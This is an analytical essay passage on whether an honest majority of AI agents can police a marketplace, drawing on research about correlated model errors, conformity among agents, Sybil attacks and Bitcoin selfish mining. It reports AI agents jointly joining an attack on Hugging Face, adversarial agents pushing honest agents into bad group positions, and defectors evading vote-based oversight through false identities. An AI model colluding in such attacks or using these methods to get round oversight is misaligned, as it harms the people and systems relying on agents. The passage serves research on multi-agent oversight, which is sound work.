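The table assumed that different models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by comparing hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures. One model from Google and one from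 the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

A verdict usually has only two options, so any two sellers who judge a case wrongly will agree. Whether they fail independently therefore depends on how often they get the same cases wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that takes this into account. In the simplest case, with two options and definite answers, it is the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance rate. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree in 82 percent of cases, since both are right in 81 percent and both wrong in 1 percent. If they agree in 91 percent, the measure is 0.5, halfway between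 independent and identical. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. More capable models would thus make fewer mistakes as voters, but the other voters would be less likely to correct the mistakes that remain.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41 percent). In the marketplace, voters might therefore be lenient toward an accused seller that runs on a model like theirs, even without colluding.

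These models are old by now, but work from 2026 points the same way:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote could not pick it out.
- A panel of nine models that judged how pairs of statements relate was worth about two independent voters, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).
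- In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), repeated calls to language models for trading signals had errors with a correlation of 0.96, so three votes were worth 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as a single call. Three independent votes would have reached 64.9 percent.

A marketplace's options for dealing with shared errors depend on which errors the sellers share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 language models on four tasks to work out how many votes an approval should require when wrong approvals and wrong rejections are not equally harmful. Suppose a polished false claim tends to fool most honest sellers at once, whereas their mistakes about true claims are scattered. Once the sellers have agreed on the tally, a rule that 30 votes are enough to convict would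 catch some false claims that a majority vote would miss, with little risk to innocent sellers. The threshold must stay well above the number of defectors, or they could convict a competitor almost by themselves.

All of these tests measure errors of knowledge or judgment, but an agent may also break a norm knowingly, and there is less evidence on whether agents do this together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. It found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on an unsanctioned message board in the main period took part in the attack. The board mostly drew agents looking to cheat, so an ordinary group might join in less readily. Anderson concludes that when one instance of a model goes wrong in some situation, others are likely to follow,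 and recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family.

### The case for uniform agents

Uniformity also has an advantage. If all 100 agents run on one model with a 10 percent chance of defecting, there is a 90 percent chance that the group contains no defectors. With 100 independent agents, that chance is about 0.003 percent. Which group is safer depends on how much harm a few defectors can do. The independent group is far safer if it takes 34 defectors to cause serious harm. But if a single defector can do something irreversible, the uniform group is safer, because it has only a 10 percent chance of containing any defectors, while the independent group is almost certain to contain at least one.

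Agents may also be uniform whatever a marketplace's designers prefer. Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy of it, so most organisations will rent or adapt an existing one. Those that train their own have good reason to imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if developers use one generation of models to help build the next, the new models may inherit the character of the old. Sound and unsound AIs would then seldom exist side by side. Either nearly all would be sound, and an honest majority would have few defectors to deal with, or nearly all would be unsound, and there would be no honest majority.

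This argument assumes that models built the same way will behave the same way. But owners fine-tune models on different data for different jobs, and a sales agent trained to maximise revenue may lie where another copy of the same base model would not. One possible reply is that fine-tuning mostly directs a general system towards a task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. How far this is true is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the fine-tuning method.

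When all the agents share a model, testers can also concentrate their efforts on it. If they reduce its chance of defecting to below 5.2 percent, a uniform group becomes less likely to exceed the limit than a group of four models with a 10 percent chance each. But a uniform group lacks a differently built model that might report a problem every copy of the flawed one overlooks.

### How agents sway one another

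Agents that start out independent may not stay that way once they can see what the others do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model, in which each agent holds one of two opinions, such as a preference for cats or dogs. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses which to support. The agents have no memory, and nobody tells them to agree. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the choices fit one formula:

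P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here P is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion, and m is that opinion's lead in the group, from −1 (nobody holds it) to 1 (everybody does). The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, h measures the agent's own bias towards the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time, but only 4 percent of the time if everyone else holds the second. A group that starts evenly split will therefore drift towards the first opinion. A group that starts almost united behind the second will stay there for a very long time, with about 94 percent of its members supporting an opinion that most would reject in an evenly split group. With a slightly stronger bias, h = 0.3, the group moves to the first opinion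 from any starting point.

De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state collective misalignment. It was possible for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a small version of Gemini, and about 30 percent with a small version of ChatGPT. The Gemini and ChatGPT versions did little or no reasoning before they answered. An attacker can push a group into the trap by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and removing them once the others have adopted it. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent are enough for some pairs, but one experiment used 35 stubborn agents alongside 50 ordinary ones, or 41 percent of those present. The 35 reversed the position of the 50 on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, and the 50 kept their new position after the stubborn agents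 left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

"Misaligned" here means only that a group has moved away from its own usual preference, which could be good or bad. The agents also had no evidence to consider except one another's opinions, whereas a seller could test the kettle. But evidence may not be enough to prevent conformity. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related study in which models compared the lengths of lines. They were always right when they answered alone, but gave some wrong answers when the prompt reported that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more to "scientists" or "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots".

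Honest agents can recover from the influence of adversaries once those adversaries are replaced. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), 12 agents running on Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and the adversaries among them always chose to dismiss it. In a borderline case, the honest agents' average probability of dismissing the alert was 61 percent with two adversaries and 68 percent with five. When Magistrali and Shani replaced six adversaries with honest agents after up to 30 rounds, the average returned close to its original level.

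The two studies are compatible. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a group can get trapped only if β is greater than 1, which means that a small shift in the group's opinion can cause a larger shift in what its members choose next. Magistrali and Shani estimated the corresponding number for their agents at no more than 0.904, which implies that adversaries can move the group only while they are present. However, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out values above 1. All four groups that lost their adversaries without getting replacements also had later periods, not visible in the averages, when at least three quarters of the honest agents again chose to dismiss the alert. An operator can at least measure the danger in advance, since Magistrali and Shani used only records from before the attack to predict the average response to two, four and five adversaries to within one percentage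 point.

Many norms are conventions, which agents follow partly because others do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and rewarded both for naming the same letter. After a group had settled on one letter, a committed minority began to name another every time. In similar experiments with people, overturning a convention takes about 25 percent of the group. With language models, the figure ranged from 2 percent (about one agent in 48) for Llama 3 70B to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B, and it also depended on which letter was already in use. In a follow-up with other models and conventions, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found one pair of labels where 3 percent could move a group from one to the other, but moving it back took more than 63 percent. For another pair, no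 committed group of any size could make the others switch.

A marketplace that has resisted pressure towards one bad norm may therefore still adopt another. But each group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, and the group's choice of letter or label made no moral difference. There are reasons not to lie to customers, which might make a norm against it harder to overturn, though neither study tested this.

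A secret ballot would remove some of the pressure to conform. Each agent in De Marzo and colleagues' simulations sees how the others currently stand, which the marketplace's software could prevent by collecting sealed votes and revealing them together. But the agents in the experiments by Magistrali and Shani and by Ashery and colleagues chose without seeing their partner's current choice, and their memory of earlier rounds was still enough to sway them. Sellers will also remember earlier verdicts.

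### Spreading cooperation with a few seed agents

Influence can also work in favour of a norm. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses whether to cooperate with the other and then votes. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-14B, on persuasive arguments for cooperating, and placed this "seed" in a team with four unmodified copies of the model. The team's cooperation rate rose from 24.8 to 62.2 percent. In teams of ten or fifteen, one seed raised the rate to 98 percent or more.

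Most of the effect came from the seed's arguments. When the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, the cooperation rate was only 38 percent. Some of the effect lasted after the seeds were removed. When Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds in three-seed teams that had reached full cooperation with unmodified agents, the rate fell to 82.5 percent. However, the remaining agents could still see the result of the previous round, so they may have been continuing a pattern without having adopted the norm. A team of only seeds cooperated 95.6 percent of the time, about four times as often as a team of unmodified copies of the same base model. This counts against the idea that agents with the same base model will always behave alike.

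Seeds have less influence where agents can't address the whole group. Hsing and colleagues also ran a survival simulation in which 100 agents trade in pairs and can break their promises. Without seeds, about 35 percent of dealings between ordinary agents ended in a completed trade. Making 20 or 40 percent of the agents seeds brought no improvement. Making half of them seeds raised the overall figure only to 38 percent, although late in the simulation it reached 55 percent, compared with 18 percent without seeds. A few exemplary sellers may therefore change little in a marketplace where sellers deal mostly with one customer or supplier at a time.

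The same method can spread defection. Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent on arguments for defecting and placed it among unmodified Llama agents, whose cooperation rate fell from 62 to 13 percent. The test did not examine whether larger teams are also easier to win over to defection. If they are, a single persuasive defector would have a great deal of influence in a discussion open to all ninety honest sellers. Hsing and colleagues also leave open whether cooperative arguments would hold up against adversaries that deceive strategically.

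## Copies, false identities and what counts as one agent

Every calculation so far has given each seller one vote, but if accounts are free, the ten defectors can open more. Under the two-thirds requirement for networks where messages may be late, 90 honest sellers can tolerate up to 44 accounts run by defectors. With 45 accounts, the defectors can block every verdict. With 91, they win any simple majority vote. With 181, or about eighteen each, they hold more than two thirds of the votes and can convict anyone.

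In a Sybil attack, one participant gains influence by posing as many participants. Premise 3, that votes track distinct agents, assumes the marketplace can prevent such attacks.

### Why agents cannot check identities by themselves

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether participants in a large network can prevent Sybil attacks without an authority that vouches for each participant's identity. The model's assumptions favour the defenders. Every message reaches every participant within a known time, nobody can block anyone else's messages, and participants can use encryption. But they know one another only through messages. An honest participant presents one identity, while a faulty one may present several. To decide which identities to accept, a participant can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or vouching by identities it has already accepted.

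Without an agency, the only direct test is a task that one participant could not do twice in the time allowed. Suppose the marketplace sends each account its own puzzle and allows one minute for the answer, which is how long the slowest honest seller's computer needs. A defector whose computer is ten times as fast can solve ten puzzles in that time and pass as ten sellers. Ten such defectors would have 100 votes against the honest sellers' 90. A harder puzzle would not help, because it would shut out the slowest honest sellers. Douceur proved that, in general, a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate one can present ρ identities, whether the test measures computing power, storage or network capacity.

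The marketplace must also test all accounts at the same time. If it tests each one at registration, a defector can solve a puzzle, register, and then reuse the same computer for any number of other accounts. Storage tests are harder to cheat this way, because the marketplace can have each account store a large block of random data and keep asking for pieces of it. However, the data would have to fill most of the seller's disk for as long as the account existed.

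Letting accounts vouch for one another makes the problem of false accounts worse. If a new account needs five vouchers, the ten defectors can vouch for as many false accounts as they like. If an account needs twenty, ten defectors with twice the minimum resources can first pass as twenty sellers and then vouch without limit. Even a single defector with minimal resources can exploit honest vouchers who run their tests at different times. It splits the ninety honest sellers into 18 groups of five and takes each group's test under a different name, which gives it 18 names with five vouchers each.

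Douceur concluded that a network without an authority can keep identities distinct only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone checks all identities simultaneously, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. They look no more realistic for AI agents, since some run on laptops and others in data centres.

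Some systems that seem to work without an authority depend on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses had nothing to do with the network, but would have removed much of its protection against false identities. A marketplace that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies in the same way.

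### Accounts and owners in practice

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found its database unprotected. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the agents had only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit how fast agents could be registered, so anyone could have added millions more with a simple loop of code. At Moltbook's average, ten owners would have 880 accounts, almost ten times as many as the ninety honest sellers.

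Most of these accounts did little, so the ratio overstates how many agents each owner was using. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted 55,932 agents that posted or commented over fourteen days. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments. Their share fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened, so a central authority solved this problem, not the other agents. Li also used the timing of posts to estimate whether agents were acting on their own. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent posted at the regular intervals expected of software running by itself, while 54.8 percent posted so irregularly that a human was probably prompting them. The number of accounts was therefore a poor measure of the number of people or independent agents.

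Moltbook's agents weren't voting on punishments, but false identities are also widespread in a system built to establish which agents deserve trust. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registers where anyone can list an AI agent and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. Owners can get around that restriction by rating from a new wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registers on three blockchains up to May 2026. They traced where each reviewer's wallet first got its money and flagged reviewers who shared a source. These made up 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base would have none.

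A common source of funds does not prove a common owner, since unrelated people may buy their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing. A single rating was enough to move a typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

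### Four ways of counting

If one running agent operates 91 accounts, 90 of them are false identities. But a defector could start 91 copies of its agent, each with its own account, memory and reasoning. Given enough hardware, the copies would pass all of Douceur's tests, because there really are 91 of them. The marketplace then has to decide whether to give them 91 votes.

It could count accounts, running instances, underlying models, or the people and companies responsible for the agents. These give very different results:

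| Case | Per account | Per instance | Per model | Per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with 91 accounts | 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One company running 1,000 copies of a model, each with an account | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 shopkeepers, each running one copy of the same model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One company running ten agents on ten different models | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Counting accounts works only if something else limits how many accounts each participant can open. Counting instances removes false identities but gives more votes to anyone who can afford to run more copies, and it is unclear what counts as one instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance roughly as one user's chat session with a model. Under this definition, regenerating an answer creates a new instance, so a defector could use it to create another voter.

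Giving each model one vote accounts for the risk that copies share faults, but it leaves a thousand unrelated shopkeepers who use the same model with one vote between them. It also requires a rule for when two models count as different. If any change to a model's weights makes it a new model, a defector can produce 91 models by slightly fine-tuning the same one 91 times. If small changes don't count, somebody has to decide how large a change must be, and a small change may be enough to make an honest seller lie.

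Counting owners gives the most sensible results in the table, since a dishonest owner can give all its agents the same instructions. Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting influence per principal, meaning the person or organisation behind the wallets, instead of per wallet. But owners can hide behind shell companies. Counting owners also doesn't help if an attacker takes over other people's agents, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as another form of Sybil attack. If one defector hijacks 46 of the ninety honest sellers' agents, every vote still belongs to a different owner, but the honest sellers have lost their majority.

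### When a thousand copies deserve a thousand votes

Since copies can fail together, the right unit for counting votes depends partly on what could go wrong. It makes most sense to count by owner if the main danger is dishonest instructions, by instance if it is hijacking by malicious messages, and by model if it is a flaw in training. A marketplace faces all three dangers, so it could require a conviction to be supported by two thirds of the owners and by agents on several different models. However, each added requirement gives defectors another way to block a conviction.

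A vote also combines evidence, and more copies of an agent don't necessarily add any. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question to what the group already has. Suppose an accused seller is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each witness is right 70 percent of the time. If two independent witnesses say "guilty", the probability of guilt rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84 percent. If the second witness only repeated the first, it stays at 70 percent. The reports look the same either way, so a rule that uses only the reports can't give the right probability in both cases.

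Bara tested this by having a small language model read memos about invented companies and estimate their revenue. A simple method then combined the estimates as if they were independent and produced a range meant to contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, this fell to 26.3 percent because the range was far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, it was 92.7 percent, the same as for a method that accounted for shared sources.

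Repeated readings of a memo can still help, since one reading may catch what another misses. But the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, and its reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. Bara's formulas then imply that any number of copies reading one memo are worth only about 1.2 independent reports. So a thousand copies that read the same customer review deserve little more than one vote in total, while a thousand that each buy and time a kettle may deserve close to a thousand votes on how fast that kettle boils, provided they don't all make the same timing error.

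The marketplace can't find out which case it faces by comparing the reports. Bara tried a filter that grouped reports with similar wording and counted each group once. The number of groups changed a lot when the wording changed, but hardly changed when the number of original sources changed fourfold. A voter would have to show where its evidence came from, for example with a receipt for the kettle, and a dishonest voter has reason to forge that proof.

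If defectors copy themselves, the honest sellers could do the same. If all 100 sellers ran ten instances each, the honest side would win by 900 to 100, the same ratio as before. But each defector could then run 91 instances, and the defectors would win by 910 to 900. Once the rules count copies, the side that spends more on them wins, even if it has fewer members. If the rules instead allow one instance per seller, defectors will still run as many as they can hide, while honest sellers will by definition keep to one.

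### Returning under a new name

False identities also weaken punishment. A seller that loses its listings can register under a new name the next day and start with a blank record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how this harms a group that relies on reputation.

In their model, players meet in random pairs. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. If names are permanent, everyone will cooperate under this rule: cooperate with newcomers and with players who kept the rule in the last round, and defect against those who broke it. A player that cheats once and then returns to the rule gains 1 point in the first round (2 instead of 1) and loses 2 in the next (−1 instead of 1). Cheating therefore doesn't raise a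 player's expected score as long as the player has at least an even chance of playing the next round.

If agents can change names freely, a cheat can collect 2 points, take a new name, and meet a trusting partner in the next round. The group can prevent this by treating newcomers badly until they have built up a record, which Friedman and Resnick compare to paying dues. It could instead threaten to end all cooperation after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one mistake could end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than distrusting every newcomer.

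The marketplace could collect dues by withholding a new seller's income for the first month. A convicted cheat would then lose a month's income every time it came back as a new seller, but so would every honest newcomer. This may be a heavy burden for AI agents, many of which exist only for a single task and would never get past the month without income. Reputation would have to attach to their owners instead.

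Giving new accounts less voting weight has a similar problem. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which designs a shared knowledge base for AI agents, starts every agent at a low weight and raises it only after other agents have approved its contributions. But creating an agent costs almost nothing, and the paper acknowledges that enough newcomers could outvote the established members. If a new account in the marketplace had a hundredth of a vote, the ten defectors could outvote the ninety honest sellers by opening just over 8,000 accounts.

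### Where each remedy puts the trust

If votes are weighted by computing power, as in Bitcoin, or by deposits, a participant gains no voting power by splitting into a hundred accounts. The marketplace then depends on defectors not holding most of the hardware or the money. Charging a fixed fee per account keeps one vote per account but means that each false account costs money. Friedman and Resnick point out that such a fee lets a group trust newcomers from the start, though it excludes those who would gain less than the fee by joining.

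A buyer can also rely on its own history. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers of services to AI agents by tracing chains of past payments from a buyer's existing trusted network to the seller. False accounts that pay only one another don't help, because no chain connects them to the buyer. Ramji and colleagues tested this on records of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in total. In simulated attacks, manipulating the seller ratings for 813 buyers cost the attacker about 20 percent of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard recommendation method.

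With this protection, each buyer gets its own ratings. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation system, meaning one that treats all identities alike, can fully resist false identities, while some asymmetric ones can. Asymmetric ratings help a buyer avoid a cheat, but a group verdict needs a single list of voters that everyone accepts.

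Registration can provide such a list. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance an ID, which could record which other instances created it. A marketplace could then trace 91 copies back to a common ancestor and count them once. The ID is reliable only if nobody can alter it, forge it or attach it to a different agent, and digital signatures can help prevent all three. The marketplace must also trust whoever issued the ID. A company that runs agents for its customers could issue reliable IDs, but a defector that runs its own agents could give its 91 copies unrelated ones.

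Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore discuss binding agents to a legal identity, such as a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. An intermediary could keep the owner's name confidential and reveal it only when necessary. People would then have to trust the intermediary and whoever certifies the agents, and either can fail. One certifier, TRUSTe, often didn't check the website privacy policies it certified, and the sites it certified were less trustworthy on average than others. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that identity schemes for agents were still at an early stage and that it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale.

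Governments already keep track of distinct people, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes building on this. An issuer, such as a state, would give each eligible person at most one digital credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person who has not yet registered there, without revealing who they are. Neither the issuer nor the websites could trace what the holder does. A seller that lost its listings could not return under a new name, because its owner would have no second credential. Friedman and Resnick proposed much the same thing in 2001, as "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers.

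Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that none becomes too powerful, but this lets each person get a credential from each issuer. If the marketplace accepted credentials from five issuers, the ten defectors could obtain 50, enough to block every verdict if the honest sellers used only one each. Owners can also lend their credentials. If websites don't limit how often a credential can be used, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AIs. Even with a limit of one account per credential, the ten defectors would need to borrow only 35 credentials to reach 45 votes, and a company could ask its employees for theirs.

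An honest majority can get an accurate count of votes, but apparently only by trusting an outside party or system. If the marketplace's operator checks every owner and gives each one vote, the honest sellers again win by 90 to 10, and a removed seller has trouble coming back. But the operator could also admit 91 defectors or turn honest sellers away. Keeping the list of voters is still a narrower task than judging every accusation, because the operator only has to know who owns each agent, while judging an accusation may require knowing how quickly a kettle boils.

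## Selfish mining and how a minority profits from breaking the rules

Even where extra accounts bring no extra votes, a participant may do better by breaking the rules. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a group with well under half of Bitcoin's computing power can earn more than its share this way, even if everyone else follows the rules. This contradicts Premise 4, which says that a minority cannot profit from breaking them. Nakamoto expected Bitcoin's rewards to keep even an attacker with most of the computing power in line, because such an attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules" and collect new coins. In the mailing-list message *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, Nakamoto required only that the honest nodes together have more computing power than any single attacker.

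### How mining pays

Miners are the nodes that add blocks to Bitcoin's record. They compete to solve a puzzle based on the latest block, and whoever solves it may publish the next block and collect a reward in new coins and fees. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. If two miners publish at about the same time, the chain splits into two branches, and each miner works on the block it received first. Once one branch becomes longer, all miners switch to it, and the blocks on the shorter branch earn nothing.

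Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that the chain grows by about one block every ten minutes, no matter how much work is wasted. A miner's long-run income therefore depends on its share of the accepted blocks, not on how many it finds. A small miner may wait years for a block, so miners form pools that work together and divide the rewards. If everyone publishes each block as soon as they find it, as the rules require, a pool with 40 percent of the mining power gets about 40 percent of the rewards.

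### Hiding a block

Eyal and Sirer's pool keeps its new blocks secret. Its next step depends on how many blocks its secret branch is ahead of the public chain.

- **No lead.** The pool works on the public chain like everyone else. If it finds a block, it hides it and has a lead of one.
- **Lead of one.** If the pool finds another block, its lead grows to two. If the honest miners find one first, the pool immediately publishes its hidden block, which creates a tie.
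- **Tie.** The pool works on its own block. So does a share g of the honest miners, because the pool's block reached them first. If the pool finds the next block, it earns two rewards. If an honest miner finds it on top of the pool's block, each side earns one. If an honest miner finds it on top of the rival block, the honest miners earn both rewards and the pool loses its block.
- **Lead of two.** If the honest miners find a block, the pool publishes both of its own. Its branch is one block longer, so the honest miners have to abandon the block they have just found.
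- **Lead of three or more.** Each time the honest miners find a block, the pool publishes one of its own and its lead shrinks by one. The honest miners' blocks will earn nothing, because the pool already has a longer branch ready.

The pool takes a risk only when it has a single hidden block. With a longer lead, it knows the honest miners are wasting their work. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) describes the strategy as entirely about getting other miners to work on blocks that will probably be lost. The paper credits Bahack with independently inventing a version of it.

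### When hiding blocks pays

Eyal and Sirer worked out how often the pool is in each state. If the pool has a share a of the computing power, up to one half, its share R of the rewards is:

R = [a(1 − a)²(4a + g(1 − 2a)) − a³] / [1 − a(1 + (2 − a)a)]

This exceeds the pool's fair share whenever a is greater than (1 − g)/(3 − 2g). The threshold is one third if honest miners always ignore the pool's block in a tie (g = 0), one quarter if half of them build on it (g = 1/2), and zero if they all do (g = 1).

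For a pool with 40 percent of the power and g = 0, the numerator of the formula is 0.4 × 0.36 × 1.6 − 0.064 = 0.1664 and the denominator is 0.344, so the pool earns 48.4 percent of the rewards. Of every 1,000 blocks that miners find, the pool finds 400 and loses 59, while the honest miners find 600 and lose 236. At first the pool is worse off, because it earns 341 rewards instead of 400. But only 705 of the 1,000 blocks have entered the chain, so Bitcoin makes the puzzle easier until the chain grows at its normal speed again. The pool then earns about 484 of every 1,000 rewards.

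When participants divide a fixed total in proportion to their accepted work, an attacker gains by causing waste if it loses a smaller fraction of its work than the others lose of theirs. In this example, the pool loses 15 percent of its blocks and the honest miners lose 39 percent.

| Pool's share of computing power | Share of rewards, g = 0 | Share of rewards, g = 1/2 | Share of rewards, g = 1 |
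|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

A pool with a tenth of the power, like the ten defectors in the marketplace, would lose most of its income at g = 0 and gain a little at g = 1. Eyal and Sirer argued that a pool could push g close to 1 with a Sybil attack. The pool would fill the network with false miners that do no mining but spot rival blocks early and spread the pool's block instead. As a remedy, they proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length. This sets g to one half, whatever the pool's connections, and should deter any pool with less than a quarter of the power.

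### Better strategies lower the threshold

Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, searched for the most profitable way to break the rules. In their model, an attacker decides after every new block whether to give up its branch, publish enough to overtake the public chain, publish enough to tie, or wait. Everyone else is honest, and blocks reach the whole network before anyone finds another. The best strategies were only slightly better than Eyal and Sirer's. With a third of the mining power and g = 0, the original strategy breaks even, while the best one earns 33.7 percent of the rewards. With 47.5 percent of the power, the original earns 78.3 percent and the best earns 80.2 percent.

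The improvement comes partly from sometimes continuing to work on a branch that has fallen behind, which weakens Eyal and Sirer's remedy. Under Bitcoin's original rule, an attacker that draws level late attracts no honest miners, because they have already chosen the block they heard of first. If they choose at random, as the remedy requires, half of them will switch to the attacker's branch. Sapirshtein and colleagues found that the remedy therefore protects only against attackers with less than 23.21 percent of the power, not 25 percent.

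With network delays included in the model, the threshold disappeared, and every miner, however small, had some profitable way to break the rules. Delays sometimes split the chain. If a split lasts long enough, a miner may have nine blocks on one branch while the other miners have ten on the second. The rules require the miner to give up all nine, but it may do better to try for two more blocks before the others find one. Such long splits should be very rare, so a small miner would gain little from this.

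Selfish mining can also finance other violations. According to Sapirshtein and colleagues, an attacker that profits from hiding blocks can try to take back its own payments at no extra cost, because it is already building a secret rival branch. Nakamoto's calculation gives the payee the attacker's chance of success, but even a low chance does not deter an attacker that loses nothing by failing.

### How a minority can become a majority

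With 40 percent of the mining power and g = 0, members of the selfish pool earn 21 percent more than they would if everyone kept the rules, while miners outside it earn 14 percent less. With 45 percent of the power, members earn 45 percent more and outsiders 37 percent less. Outsiders therefore have more reason to join as the pool grows, and members have reason to admit them because each member's income rises with the pool's size. Eyal and Sirer expected such a pool to grow until it had a majority. It could then stop hiding blocks, ignore everyone else's, and collect all the rewards, so it would have no reason to admit anyone else.

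This argument applies to rational miners. Honest miners would refuse to join, and Eyal and Sirer accept that enough refusals would keep the pool below the threshold. Even at g = 0, however, miners with more than two thirds of the computing power would have to refuse, and Eyal and Sirer guessed that few were so principled. Buterin (2015) similarly argues in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that Bitcoin's method is secure if the attacker has less than a quarter of the power and the other miners are rational and don't collude. But he adds that once an attack is large enough to succeed, it costs nothing and other miners gain by going along with it.

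Selfish mining had not happened on Bitcoin by 2015, according to Sapirshtein and colleagues, although Eyal and Sirer had noted in 2013 that some pools already exceeded a quarter of the mining power, and at times a third. One reason may be that hiding blocks does not pay off right away. The attacker earns less than an honest miner until Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty, which happens only every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks. Miners may also hold back because their equipment and coins could lose value if one pool took control. Other violations may be easier to miss. *Staircase Unrestricted Uncle Maker Attack* examined about 50,000 blocks from three blockchains related to Ethereum and judged it highly likely that four mining pools were manipulating the timestamps on their blocks.

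### Qubic's campaign against Monero

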